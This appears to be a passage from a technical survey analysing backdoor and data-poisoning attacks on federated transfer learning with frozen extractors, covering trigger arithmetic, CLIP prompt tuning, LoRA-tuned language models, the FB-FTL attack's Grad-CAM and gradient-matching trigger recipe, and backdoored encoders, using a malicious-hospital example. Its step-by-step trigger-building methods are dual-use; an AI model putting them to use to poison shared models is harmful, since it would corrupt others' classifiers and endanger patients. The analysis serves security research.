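Suppose an embedding has two numbers, where the first responds to diseased tissue and the second responds slightly to bright corners. A clean scan of diseased tissue has $\phi(x) = (1, 0)$, and the square barely changes this, so the stamped version has $\phi(\tilde{x}) = (1, 0.05)$. The "healthy" logit rises in proportion to $1^2 + 0.05^2 = 1.0025$ for the stamped scan and to 1 for the clean scan, so the clean scan's logit rises 99.75% as much.

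The hospital wanted the model to associate the square with "healthy", but it has mostly trained the model to associate diseased tissue with "healthy". The result is label flipping, a crude form of poisoning that mislabels samples without using a trigger. The honest hospitals' correctly labelled scans push the logit back down for both clean and stamped scans.

Now suppose the extractor reacts strongly to the square, which also hides part of the tissue, so that $\phi(\tilde{x}) = (0.2, 1)$. The clean scan then gets $0.2 / 1.04$, or about 19%, of the rise. Most of what the head learns applies to the square. (A bias term in the head would add the same amount to every scan's logit, which makes things somewhat worse for the attacker in both cases.)

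In a fully trainable network, the attacker can move from the first case to the second because the gradient also reaches the extractor, where training can strengthen the response to the square a little at each step. Freezing the extractor prevents this by keeping $\phi(\tilde{x})$ fixed.

### A weak trigger is expensive, not impossible

No head could tell the two scans apart if $\phi(\tilde{x})$ equalled $\phi(x)$ exactly. But a linear head can use a difference of 0.05 by giving it a very large weight. Suppose the head should score a clean diseased scan at $-1$ and a stamped one at $+1$, with positive scores meaning "healthy". The weights $(-1, 1.2)$ are enough with the strong trigger, but the weak trigger requires $(-1, 40)$.

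A weight of 40 takes a long time to learn. Each step on a stamped scan changes the second weight in proportion to the second number of the embedding, which is 0.05 for the weak trigger and 1 for the strong one. For the weak trigger, the weight has to grow 33 times as large at a twentieth of the speed, so with gradients of equal size the attacker would need about 670 times as many steps. The weight is also hard to keep that large. Any clean scan with 0.05 in that position gets the same score as a stamped one, and if the honest hospitals have such scans, their training reduces the weight. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also reduces it.

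Many heads have several layers. The first layer still follows the formula, so one step on $\tilde{x}$ changes its response to $x$ in proportion to $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(\tilde{x})$. Later layers can amplify a small difference, so a deep head should make weak triggers somewhat easier to learn. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and testing it would require varying the head's depth while keeping the trigger the same.

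### Feature alignment

Freezing is only half of what some systems do to carry knowledge from one dataset to another. Hallaji and colleagues describe federated transfer learning as taking a model built on source data and aligning it to a target domain. In the version that Arazzi and colleagues attack, each client adds an alignment term to its loss, called CORAL, short for correlation alignment. It compares how the model's outputs vary on the public data with how they vary on the client's own:

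$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\big\| C_S - C_T \big\|_F^2$$

Here $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the outputs on the public and the private data, $d$ is the number of outputs, and the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The client minimises the cross-entropy plus $\alpha$ times this term.

Arazzi and colleagues print a different formula, which subtracts the raw outputs on the private data from those on the public data, though their text says that the original method matches covariances. Taken literally, their formula would compare the first public image with the first private one, regardless of what they show, and would push the head to give unrelated images the same output. This may just be loose notation.

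Covariance matching probably does little to a trigger. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of a hospital's scans carry the square, and the square shifts their outputs by a vector $\delta$ but otherwise leaves their spread as it was. The covariance then grows by

$$\epsilon\,(1 - \epsilon)\,\delta\,\delta^{\top}$$

With 100 stamped scans out of 2,000, $\epsilon$ is 5%, and a shift of one unit adds 0.0475 to that output's variance. If the variance was 1 before, the alignment term barely changes. The honest hospitals have no stamped scans, so their alignment terms don't involve the square. Because the extractor is frozen, the term can only adjust the head and can't change how visible the square is in $\phi(\tilde{x})$. A malicious hospital could also leave the term out of its own training, though that would go beyond data poisoning. These conclusions follow from the formula but still need testing, since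 Arazzi and colleagues report no run with the alignment switched off.

In the two-party protocol of 2018, alignment instead pulls B's vector for a shared person towards A's. Both parties' networks are trainable, so the calculation above does not apply. A malicious B that knows some shared people in the target class could put a trigger in their records. The alignment loss would then train B's network to map triggered records to the region where A's vectors for that class lie, with those vectors replacing the labels that B lacks. B would still face the usual difficulty of clean-label poisoning, because its network can learn to match A's vectors using the rest of each record, without learning the trigger.

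B hardly needs the trigger, though, because it computes the vector for every new sample itself. It could send the vector of a person whom the model has already put in the target class, much like a replay attack in vertical learning. But A returns the label to B, so B would mislead only itself and anyone who relies on its results. These are inferences from the protocol, not experimental results.

### Ordinary triggers on a frozen extractor

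Arazzi and colleagues tested five existing attacks on frozen extractors before presenting their own, which builds the trigger from features the extractor has already learned. Their setup had ten clients, one of them malicious. The server pretrained a ResNet-18 on half of each training set, and the clients split the other half and trained four-layer heads (two-layer for GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset). The first row of the table is the attack success rate (ASR) expected without a backdoor, estimated by spreading the clean model's errors evenly over the wrong classes.

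| Trigger | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | CINIC-10: ASR | SVHN: ASR | GTSRB: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No attack* | 81.8% | *2.0%* | *3.2%* | *1.1%* | *0.1%* |
| Pixel pattern | 77.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| Square | 75.4% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Watermark | 76.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Split pattern (DBA) | 77.5% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| A3FL | 73.1% | 31.2% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

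On the three datasets with ten classes, the fixed patches and DBA did about as well as no backdoor. Only A3FL, which optimises its trigger, did clearly better. The tests don't include A3FL's ASR on a clean model, so it's unclear how much of its advantage came from poisoning.

By contrast, a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 reached 58.2% in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, where the whole network was trainable, and 86.5% when the server used FoolsGold, as it did in the frozen tests. The two set-ups differ considerably, however. Dao and colleagues' malicious clients poisoned nearly a third of their samples. Arazzi and colleagues define their 1% poisoning rate as a share of the malicious client's data, but also say that the poisoned images made up about 1% of the entire training set. Each client held only 5% of that set, so the second definition would mean that 20% of the malicious client's data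 was poisoned. The cleanest test of freezing would run the same attack with the extractor frozen and then trainable. Still, a drop from well over 50% to chance level is hard to attribute to the poisoning rate alone, since Zhu and colleagues got 67.0% with a single malicious client among 100.

The loss of clean accuracy is harder to explain. Arazzi and colleagues attribute it to label flipping, since the model links features of the original class with the target class when it can't use the trigger. The calculation with $(1, 0.05)$ predicts this, but the figures don't fit it well. The square lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.4 points. If the newly misclassified images had all gone to the target class, about another 7% of the images from other classes would have been classified as the target. The same would have happened to stamped images, because the extractor hardly distinguishes them from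 clean ones, and the ASR would have been around 9%. It was only 1.0%, so most of the new errors must have gone to other classes. FoolsGold is one possible cause, as it changes the honest clients' weights depending on what the malicious client sends.

### Prompt tuning on a frozen CLIP model

Newer systems often freeze a large pretrained model and train a small number of added parameters. In prompt tuning, these are vectors placed in the model's input. The main experiments use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. It has an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$ that map into the same space, and it classifies an image by finding the class description with the most similar embedding. With a learned prompt $P$ in place of hand-written words such as "a photo of a", the score of class $c$ is

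$$\ell_c(x; P) = \cos\big(f_I(x),\, f_T(c; P)\big)$$

Clients train $P$ on their own images, and the server averages the prompts.

A text prompt leaves the image embeddings unchanged and moves only the class vectors $f_T(c; P)$, so it acts like a head on a frozen extractor. It is even more limited in one respect, because cosine similarity ignores vector length and the attacker can't make up for a weak trigger with a large weight such as 40. For embeddings scaled to length one, the trigger can change a class's score by at most the distance between $f_I(x)$ and $f_I(\tilde{x})$, whatever the prompt. *SABRE-FL* (2025), a defence for this setting, gives a related reason to expect weak attacks, since the trigger can affect the shared model only by biasing prompt updates consistently enough to survive averaging.

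Visual prompts, by contrast, enter the image encoder along with the image, so they can change how the frozen layers respond to a trigger. *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested text prompts, visual prompts and both together, so its results are some of the best evidence on how much trainable capacity an attacker needs. The experiments used 20 clients, one of them malicious, and ran for 20 rounds with every client taking part in each. The next table gives the ASR under plain averaging for a fixed patch, for a "blended" pattern mixed faintly into the image, and for A3FL. Caltech101 contains images of everyday objects, Oxford Flowers contains flower species, and UCF101 contains human actions.

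| Trigger | Dataset | Text prompts | Visual prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Caltech101 | 2.1% | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Patch | Oxford Flowers | 6.9% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Patch | UCF101 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Blended | Caltech101 | 24.5% | 10.1% | 77.3% |
| Blended | Oxford Flowers | 27.9% | 26.4% | 26.8% |
| Blended | UCF101 | 52.4% | 36.3% | 51.0% |
| A3FL | Caltech101 | 64.6% | 56.7% | 96.0% |
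| A3FL | Oxford Flowers | 97.9% | 20.3% | 89.0% |
| A3FL | UCF101 | 49.9% | 40.2% | 33.9% |

On Caltech101, every trigger worked best when both kinds of prompt were trainable, and the patch showed the same jump on UCF101. On Oxford Flowers, the extra capacity didn't help any of the three triggers. Visual prompts alone were often worse for the attacker than text prompts alone, although only visual prompts can change the image embedding. So capacity matters in some cases, but the kind of trigger made at least as much difference. A blended pattern covers the whole image and probably moves the embedding further than a patch in one corner, which would put it closer to the case with $\phi(\tilde{x}) = (0.2, 1)$.

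There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, in the full results for Caltech101, another attack, Bad-PFL, has the same ASR to two decimals with text prompts as with visual prompts under each of the nine aggregation rules. Separate runs are unlikely to agree this closely, so someone may have copied a row by mistake. Second, the division of the data favours the attacker. Each client had five classes that no other client had, and the malicious client had samples of the target class, so no honest client can have had any. Among the hospitals, this would mean that only the malicious one had scans of healthy patients.

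### Triggers fitted to the frozen encoder

Zhai and colleagues designed their own attack around the frozen encoder. Before training starts, the malicious client optimises a 32 × 32-pixel patch so that any image carrying it gets an embedding close to that of the target class's text description. A second loss term pulls the activations in the encoder's intermediate layers towards the averages for real images of the target class. The client can do this offline because it has the same encoder as everyone else and the encoder won't change. In each round, it then adjusts the patch to the current shared prompt and trains its prompt on clean and patched images.

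Across the three datasets, three kinds of prompt and nine aggregation rules, two versions of this attack averaged 95.6% and 97.7%. The strongest older attack in each setting averaged 34.6%. With a fitted trigger, even text prompts are enough, because the patch itself causes most of the shift in the embedding.

Unlike many papers on optimised triggers, this one measures how much the trigger achieves without the attack on training. On Caltech101 with text prompts, the pretrained patch alone had an ASR of 49.8%, compared with 90.4% for the full attack. About half of the full attack's ASR therefore comes from the patch acting as an adversarial example against CLIP, which requires no backdoor. The remaining 41 points don't all come from poisoning, because the full attack also keeps adjusting the patch during training.

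*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives no such breakdown. In its attack, the malicious clients alternate between training a text prompt and training a trigger, and they exchange their triggers privately. The trigger is a faint perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. On eight datasets, with the data spread evenly over the clients, the ASR ranged from 63% to 97%, and clean accuracy stayed within about two points of its level without an attack. With uneven data, the ASR ranged from 32% to nearly 100%. Researchers commonly use perturbations of this size to fool clean models, so some of the attack's success probably doesn't depend on the poisoned prompts. The text reports an ASR of zero for the untuned model, but the tables leave that entry blank.

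Both attacks change the malicious client's training procedure as well as its data, so neither is pure data poisoning. A client that only stamped its images with a trigger fitted in advance and relabelled them would match the malicious hospital more closely.

### Low-rank adapters in language models

Large language models usually get a different treatment. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

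$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is $d \times d$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, and the rank $r$ sets the trainable capacity. For $d = 4{,}096$, $A$ and $B$ together have 0.4% as many parameters as $W$ at rank 8, and 25% as many at rank 512. *ProtegoFed* (2026) calls LoRA the mainstream method for federated instruction tuning, in which clients jointly train a language model to follow instructions. The clients and server exchange only $A$ and $B$.

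LoRA freezes the original weights but not the extractor as a whole, because the matrices it adds sit inside the network and change what later layers receive. Even a rank-1 update can strengthen a trigger. In the earlier weak-trigger example, the stamped scan is $(1, 0.05)$ and the clean one is $(1, 0)$. If $W$ passes its input on unchanged, then with $A = (0, 20)$ and $B = (0, 1)^{\top}$ the layer turns the stamped vector into $(1, 1.05)$ and leaves the clean one as it was. In a later head, the clean scan's score then rises 48% as much as the stamped scan's, down from 99.75%. Several adapted layers could do this in smaller steps, without any single large weight.

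This suggests that the position of the trainable parameters matters as much as their number. A large head after a frozen extractor may learn a weak trigger less easily than a few trainable parameters inside the extractor. But the example shows only that suitable weights exist, and ordinary training may not find them.

Few measurements show how adapter rank affects backdoors. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies backdoors in federated question-answering systems and reports that planting one was noticeably harder at a rank of 512 than at 1,024 or with full fine-tuning, especially for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The attacker there is the server, which has no data of its own and so reconstructs text from the clients' gradients. Gradients carry less information at a lower rank, so the attack may have weakened because the reconstructed text was worse, not because the adapter had too little capacity for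 a backdoor. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a malicious client would fare, and both ranks are far above the commonly used range of 8 to 64.

Clients can evidently poison such training. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) considers honest clients who have unknowingly collected poisoned data, for instance from the web. An attack began to work when 2% of the data was poisoned, and at 10% the ASR was above 85% with the main task intact. Averaging gives little protection here because, if every client has some of the poison, their updates all push the model towards the same rule and the server has no clean majority to dilute it with. Ten percent is a high share for one attacker to poison, but doing so wouldn't require control of any client. *FedGraph* (2026), which adapts existing data-poisoning attacks to federated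 fine-tuning of language models, still describes their effect as underexplored.

Text triggers probably work better than the white square against a frozen feature extractor. Training on ordinary photographs does little to make a vision network respond to a square in the corner, but a language model has to represent every word in its input. A rare word used as a trigger already has its own embedding, so even a frozen model may give the poisoned sentence a clearly different representation. If so, freezing would give more protection to hospitals that classify scans than to those that classify doctors' notes.

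## Transfer learning: triggers built from features the extractor already knows

A frozen feature extractor hardly responds to a white square but responds strongly to the features it learned in pretraining, so a malicious hospital could build its trigger from those features. Arazzi and colleagues do this in FB-FTL ("FB" stands for "focused backdoor"), first released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2026. The trigger covers the part of an image that the model relies on most and fills it with features of the target class.

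FB-FTL succeeds far more often than ordinary triggers on a frozen extractor. It is less clear how much of this success comes from poisoning, since a pattern made of target-class features might also fool an unpoisoned model.

### What the attacker has

The malicious client, like every other client, has the public data and the pretrained network, and it can label its private samples as it likes. It trains on its own machine, so it can also read the gradients and the output of every layer. Arazzi and colleagues describe this as a worst case, meant to give an upper bound on what the attack can achieve.

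The malicious hospital would add triggers to some of its scans of diseased tissue, label them "healthy", and train on them together with its clean scans. It would make the triggers before training and wouldn't tamper with its model update, so this is data poisoning in the strict sense.

The attacker needs the same tools again at inference, because FB-FTL's trigger goes in a different place on each image and the attacker has to compute it for every image it wants the model to misclassify. Anyone can add a white square to a scan without these tools.

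### Finding the region that matters

To place the trigger, the attacker uses Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image led a network to its answer. A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each a grid that records where in the image some feature appears. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th map, $y^c$ for the score of class $c$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM first measures how much the score depends on each map, then adds up the maps with these weights:

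$$a_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad I = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k a_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to diseased texture and has a weight of 2 for the class "diseased", while another responds to smooth tissue and has a weight of −0.5. At the lesion, the maps have values of 0.9 and 0.2, so the weighted sum is $1.8 - 0.1 = 1.7$. Elsewhere they have values of 0.1 and 0.8, so the sum is −0.2, which ReLU sets to zero, and the heat map $I$ is nonzero only at the lesion.

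The attacker scales the heat map to run from 0 to 1 and covers every pixel above a threshold $\tau$ with the trigger $\delta$:

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1 - M) + \delta \odot M, \qquad M = \mathbb{1}(I > \tau)$$

This is the formula for stamping a square, except that the mask $M$ now follows the lesion. Arazzi and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.8 and above, the covered region was too small to hide the original object or hold enough of the target class. Lower thresholds give larger triggers, but these didn't always work better. They suggest that a large trigger picks up details of the particular images used to make it.

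### Filling the region with the target class

The method for filling the region comes from dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic examples. *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) explains the reasoning: if synthetic examples produce the same gradients as the real ones, training on either follows the same path. FB-FTL applies this to the pixels of the trigger:

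1. The attacker takes images from other classes and fills the masked region with random noise.
2. It computes the gradient $g_B$ that the pretrained model would receive from these images if their label were the target class.
3. It computes the gradient $g_T$ from real images of the target class.
4. It leaves the model alone and adjusts the trigger's pixels to reduce the matching loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = 1 - \cos(g_B, g_T)$$

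The attacker repeats these steps many times. A head with a single linear layer shows what the loss rewards. For an image $x$ with embedding $\phi(x)$, predicted probabilities $p$ and label vector $y$, the gradient of the head's weights is $(p - y)\,\phi(x)^{\top}$. For one triggered image $\tilde{x}$ and one real image $x_T$ of the target class, the cosine then splits into two factors:

$$\cos(g_B, g_T) = \cos(p_B - y,\; p_T - y) \cdot \cos\big(\phi(\tilde{x}),\, \phi(x_T)\big)$$

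The first factor lies between 0.5 and 1, and equals 1 when there are only two classes. The attacker therefore can't bring the loss close to zero unless the triggered image's embedding points in the same direction as a real target image's embedding.

Suppose an embedding has one number for diseased features and one for healthy features. A diseased scan has $(1, 0.1)$ and a healthy one has $(0.1, 1)$, so their cosine similarity is 0.20 and the loss is 0.80. If the trigger covers the lesion with healthy features and changes the diseased scan's embedding to $(0.2, 0.9)$, the cosine similarity is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01.

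Real heads have several layers, and the attack compares gradients over the pretrained model's parameters. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) interprets gradient matching in convolutional layers as matching local features, giving the most weight to those that affect the loss most. The trigger's features should therefore resemble the target class's in the earlier layers too.

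This also explains why the attack should do little damage to clean accuracy. From a scan with FB-FTL's trigger and the label "healthy", the head learns to classify healthy-looking tissue as healthy, which is consistent with the honest hospitals' data. If the trigger were a barely detectable square, the head would mostly learn to classify diseased tissue as healthy.

### Results with one malicious client in ten

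The main tests used the ten-client set-up in which fixed patches did no better than chance. One client was malicious, and its poisoning rate was 1%. A3FL, which optimises its trigger without regard to position, had the highest ASR of the older attacks, between 10% and 31%.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, FB-FTL | ASR, FB-FTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.3% | 91.1% |
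| CINIC-10 | 71.0% | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | 90.0% | 89.6% | 76.6% |
| GTSRB | 95.0% | 94.7% | 68.5% |

The attack success rate (ASR) averages 77% over these four datasets. Arazzi and colleagues report an average above 80%, which is correct if it includes their tests on text and medical images. They repeated the attack with two other extractors, VGG16 and a small convolutional network, and the ASR ranged from 61% to 93%. No extractor was consistently harder to attack than the others.

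Most of FB-FTL's results on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 are multiples of one ninetieth: 91.1% is 82 out of 90, and 71.1% is 64 out of 90. The tests may have used only 90 images, perhaps ten from each of the nine other classes. If so, 71.1% would be uncertain by about nine points either way. The server also used FoolsGold to combine the clients' updates, and FB-FTL's ASR was higher with this defence than with none.

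The attack also worked when the classes were unevenly spread over the clients. On SVHN, the ASR rose from 74.4% to 85.0% as the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ fell from 0.5 to 0.2 (a lower $\alpha$ makes the spread more uneven). Arazzi and colleagues attribute the rise to fewer honest clients having samples of the target class, which gives the attacker more influence on it. But clean accuracy on SVHN also fell from 89.2% to 74.2%, and a weaker model may be easier to fool. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 91.1% with evenly spread data and lower at every uneven setting. The results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 13 points.

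### Position and content

Arazzi and colleagues tested two weaker versions of the attack to find out what each part contributes. In one, they made a trigger by gradient matching but put it in a fixed corner. In the other, they also put random noise over the region that Grad-CAM picked out.

| Dataset | Full attack | Trigger in the corner, main region covered with noise | Trigger in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
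| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 40.0% | 32.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 22.3% |
| SVHN | 72.1% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| GTSRB | 86.5% | 33.3% | 18.9% |

The corner trigger does about as well as A3FL. Covering the original object helps most on SVHN, where it triples the ASR, but even there most of the gain comes from putting the target class's features in the object's place.

The corner trigger and the full trigger may also differ in size, because the full trigger fills whatever region Grad-CAM selects. In the threshold tests, a trigger in the right place still failed if it was too small. Testing a corner trigger that covers as many pixels as the full one would separate the effect of position from that of size.

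### How visible the trigger is

FB-FTL replaces the main object in the picture, which a person would notice much more easily than a small patch. Arazzi and colleagues measure how visible the change is with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the activations two images produce in a fixed network. Despite its name, a higher score means the images look less alike.

They also designed a version of the attack that keeps this distance small by adding it to the loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

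$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \lambda\,\text{LPIPS}(\tilde{x}, x)$$

The printed algorithm compares the unaltered image with its own copy, which would make the second term zero, but the paper's text makes the intention clear. The trigger can start from noise or from the original pixels. The table gives results for the latter, which produced the smallest distances.

| Dataset | Plain trigger: ASR | Plain trigger: distance | Blended trigger: ASR | Blended trigger: distance | Square: distance |
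|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 0.1346 | 82.2% | 0.0294 | 0.0015 |
| CINIC-10 | 73.3% | 0.0618 | 67.8% | 0.0076 | 0.0007 |
| SVHN | 72.1% | 0.2903 | 76.7% | 0.0919 | 0.0058 |
| GTSRB | 86.5% | 0.1346 | 78.7% | 0.0363 | 0.0093 |

On CIFAR-10, the plain trigger changes the image about 90 times as much as the square does, and the blended one still changes it about 20 times as much. (The plain trigger's distance is the same to four decimals on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, two very different datasets, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.)

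Visibility matters little during training, because nobody else sees the malicious client's data. At inference, a radiologist might look at the scan.

### Medical images and text

Arazzi and colleagues also tested three medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection. The plain trigger reached an ASR of 96.7% on retinal scans, 83.7% on tissue slides from colorectal cancer and 77.1% on kidney cells. With blended triggers, the ASR stayed at 93.3% or above on the retinal scans but fell by up to 19 points on the tissue slides and 16 on the kidney cells. They don't report the clean accuracy of an unattacked model, so it is unknown how much the attack harms the main task. On the retinal scans and tissue slides, clean accuracy was two to three points higher with the blended triggers than with the plain one.

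For text, the attack uses SHAP instead of Grad-CAM. SHAP estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, and the attacker replaces the most important words with others derived from the pretrained model, BERT. When the data was evenly spread, the attack changed the predicted emotion of short texts to the target in 93.4% of cases and the predicted verdict of film reviews in 71.4%.

Some of these successes on film reviews may not be real misclassifications. Reviews are classed only as positive or negative, so if the attacker replaces "dreadful" in a negative review with a word typical of positive ones, the review may really have become positive. A model that then calls it positive is correct and doesn't need a backdoor to give this answer. The same problem arises with images when the trigger covers most of the object. Arazzi and colleagues make a similar point when they write that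 a very strong perturbation may make the attack resemble targeted data poisoning.

### Backdoors and adversarial patches

An attacker can also change a model's answer without touching its training. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that caused ordinary image classifiers to see a toaster. They took networks that someone else had trained and adjusted only the pixels of the patch $p$ to maximise

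$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,r,\,l}\big[\log \Pr\big(t \mid A(p, x, l, r)\big)\big]$$

where $t$ is the target class and $A$ puts the patch on image $x$ at location $l$ with rotation and scaling $r$. Averaging over many images and positions makes one patch work almost anywhere. One network classified a photo of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, the network's answer was "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well than the patch, so the patch's effect comes mainly from fitting it to the networks.

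*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls such a patch a "ghost" backdoor because it has much the same effect as a backdoor but exploits something already present in a clean model. According to the review, an attacker can choose any pattern as a backdoor trigger, whereas a patch has to fit the model, and backdoor triggers usually succeed more often. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the same backdoor trigger should work on any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data.

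By these criteria, FB-FTL looks more like an adversarial patch than a backdoor. The attacker fits the trigger to one extractor and positions it separately for each image, so it isn't arbitrary. Only the high ASR is typical of a backdoor, but a patch that covers the main object could succeed nearly as often.

Some attacks combine the two. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, call a trigger positive if it already pushes a clean model towards the target class, and neutral if it has no effect on a clean model. A white square is neutral, so all of its success above the ordinary error rate comes from poisoning. A positive trigger has some success even on a clean model, so only the gain over that is due to poisoning, as with embedding triggers in vertical learning.

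Gradient matching is designed to produce a positive trigger. In the earlier example, a clean head might score a scan by subtracting its diseased features from its healthy ones, and classify it as healthy if the score is positive. The diseased scan, with features $(1, 0.1)$, scores −0.9. The trigger changes its features to $(0.2, 0.9)$ and its score to 0.7, so the clean head already classifies it as healthy.

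The better a trigger already fools the clean model, the less training on the poisoned scans changes that model, because each training step shrinks as the model assigns the target class a higher probability. If a clean model gives a triggered scan a 95% chance of being healthy, the step is only 5% of its full size.

### What the poisoning adds

Applying FB-FTL's triggers to a model that ten honest clients have trained would settle the matter, but Arazzi and colleagues don't report this test. Their appendices contain only details of the network architectures and pictures of triggers.

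Related attacks suggest a wide range for how often FB-FTL's triggers would work without poisoning. The patch that Zhai and colleagues fitted to a frozen CLIP model reached about half of the full attack's success rate without poisoning. Huang and colleagues report that their triggers rarely succeeded on clean classifiers and did so much more often after poisoning. But they limited how much each pixel could change, and they made the triggers on one network and tested them on another. FB-FTL's attacker can replace pixels completely and has the victims' own extractor, so its triggers should fool a clean model more often than Huang's did.

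Several of Arazzi and colleagues' own results suggest that poisoning adds little on most of the datasets:

- The ablation on trigger position used a poisoning rate of 30%, compared with 1% in the main tests. The full attack's ASR was the same on CIFAR-10 (91.1%), two points higher on CINIC-10 and four points lower on SVHN.
- Raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 50% made almost no difference on three of the four datasets.
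- With one malicious client among 100 instead of among ten, the ASR fell by at most five points. In the rough model of averaging used earlier for horizontal learning, with an erosion rate of 0.05, the strength of a backdoor would fall from 0.69 to 0.17.
- When the attacker took part for ten epochs and then left, the ASR dropped by only about 5% over the next ten.

An adversarial patch would produce all of these results, because its effect doesn't depend on the number of attackers or the amount of poison, and honest training doesn't erode it. Arazzi and colleagues also attribute the results to the frozen extractor, but they conclude that the backdoor is robust without considering whether the poisoning may have implanted little of a backdoor in the first place.

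FoolsGold may also explain the results on malicious clients. It kept the attackers at full weight and cut the weight of the honest clients, so a single attacker among 100 may have had far more than 1% of the influence. This doesn't explain as easily why a lower poisoning rate made so little difference. The test of persistence is also short compared with the *BackFed* benchmark, which followed its backdoors for 300 rounds after the attack.

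The results on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, are the best evidence that the head learns something from the poisoned images. The ASR was 68.5% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 86.5% at 30%, and it approached 100% when half of the clients were malicious. It was about 15 points higher with one attacker among five clients than with one among ten. Many of the dataset's 43 classes share the same shapes and colours, so the target class's features may not be distinctive enough to fool a clean head reliably. If so, the attack would depend more on what the head learns from the poisoned images.

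A similar doubt applies to PFedBA, an attack on personalised federated learning, in which each client adapts the shared model to its own data. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) describes how PFedBA optimises the trigger so that the backdoor task and the main task move the model towards the same weights. The backdoored model is then close to a clean one, which helps the backdoor survive personalisation and avoid detection. But the closer the two models are, the more similar their outputs on a triggered image should be, so if they are almost identical, most of the attack's effect must come from the trigger.

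### Conditions that favour the attack

Arazzi and colleagues made their public and private data by splitting each dataset in half, so the extractor learned from images of the same classes that the clients later classified, and the attacker had plenty of public examples of the target class. They name this as a limitation. The ten hospitals would more likely start from an extractor pretrained on ordinary photographs, which contain no tissue. The malicious hospital could use its own healthy scans as examples of the target class, but nobody has tested how well the extractor's features would serve as a trigger in that case.

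The attack also needs access to the gradients and layer outputs. If the extractor ran on the server or inside protected hardware, a client would see neither, and Arazzi and colleagues expect the attack would then be much less practical.

For hospitals, applying the trigger is the harder problem. To have a diseased patient at another hospital classified as healthy, the attacker would have to obtain the digital scan, compute the trigger and replace the region that shows the lesion before the model receives the scan. Someone with that much access could paste in healthy tissue from another scan, or swap in a healthy patient's scan, and even an unpoisoned model would classify the result as healthy.

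## Transfer learning: poison in the pretrained model or public data

In FB-FTL, the attacker fits a trigger to an extractor that somebody else trained. An attacker who supplies the extractor, or some of the public data used to train it, can make it respond to any trigger, even the white square. This attacker acts before the federation begins and doesn't need to control any of the ten hospitals.

### Why freezing helps this attacker

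In the FB-FTL example, the diseased scan has the embedding $(1, 0.1)$ and the healthy scan $x_T$ has $(0.1, 1)$. Suppose a backdoored extractor $\phi$ leaves these embeddings unchanged but maps a stamped diseased scan $\tilde{x}$ to $(0.15, 0.95)$. The hospitals train a head on their clean scans and get the weights $w = (-1, 1)$, where a positive score means "healthy". The healthy scan scores 0.9 and the stamped diseased scan scores 0.8, although no hospital trained on a stamped scan.

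For any linear head, the two scores can differ by at most

$$\big| w \cdot \phi(\tilde{x}) - w \cdot \phi(x_T) \big| \;\leq\; \|w\| \, \big\| \phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x_T) \big\|$$

which is $1.41 \times 0.07 = 0.1$ here. With these weights, if the healthy scan scores above 0.1, the stamped one must count as healthy too. Honest training of the head therefore makes the backdoor work, because it teaches the head what healthy embeddings look like.

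Averaging doesn't dilute the backdoor either, since all ten hospitals have the same extractor. In horizontal learning from scratch, later rounds can overwrite a malicious client's backdoor, but honest training never changes a frozen extractor. In the earlier rough model of averaging, the backdoor's erosion rate would be zero.

### Backdoored encoders

In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) built extractors of this kind from image encoders, which are feature extractors pretrained without class labels. They changed a clean encoder's weights until images with the trigger had embeddings close to those of reference images from the target class, while clean images kept nearly the same embeddings. When they trained a traffic-sign classifier on clean data, using a backdoored encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99%. In most of their tests, clean accuracy fell by no more than 1%. The attack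 also worked when they modified public encoders from Google and OpenAI.

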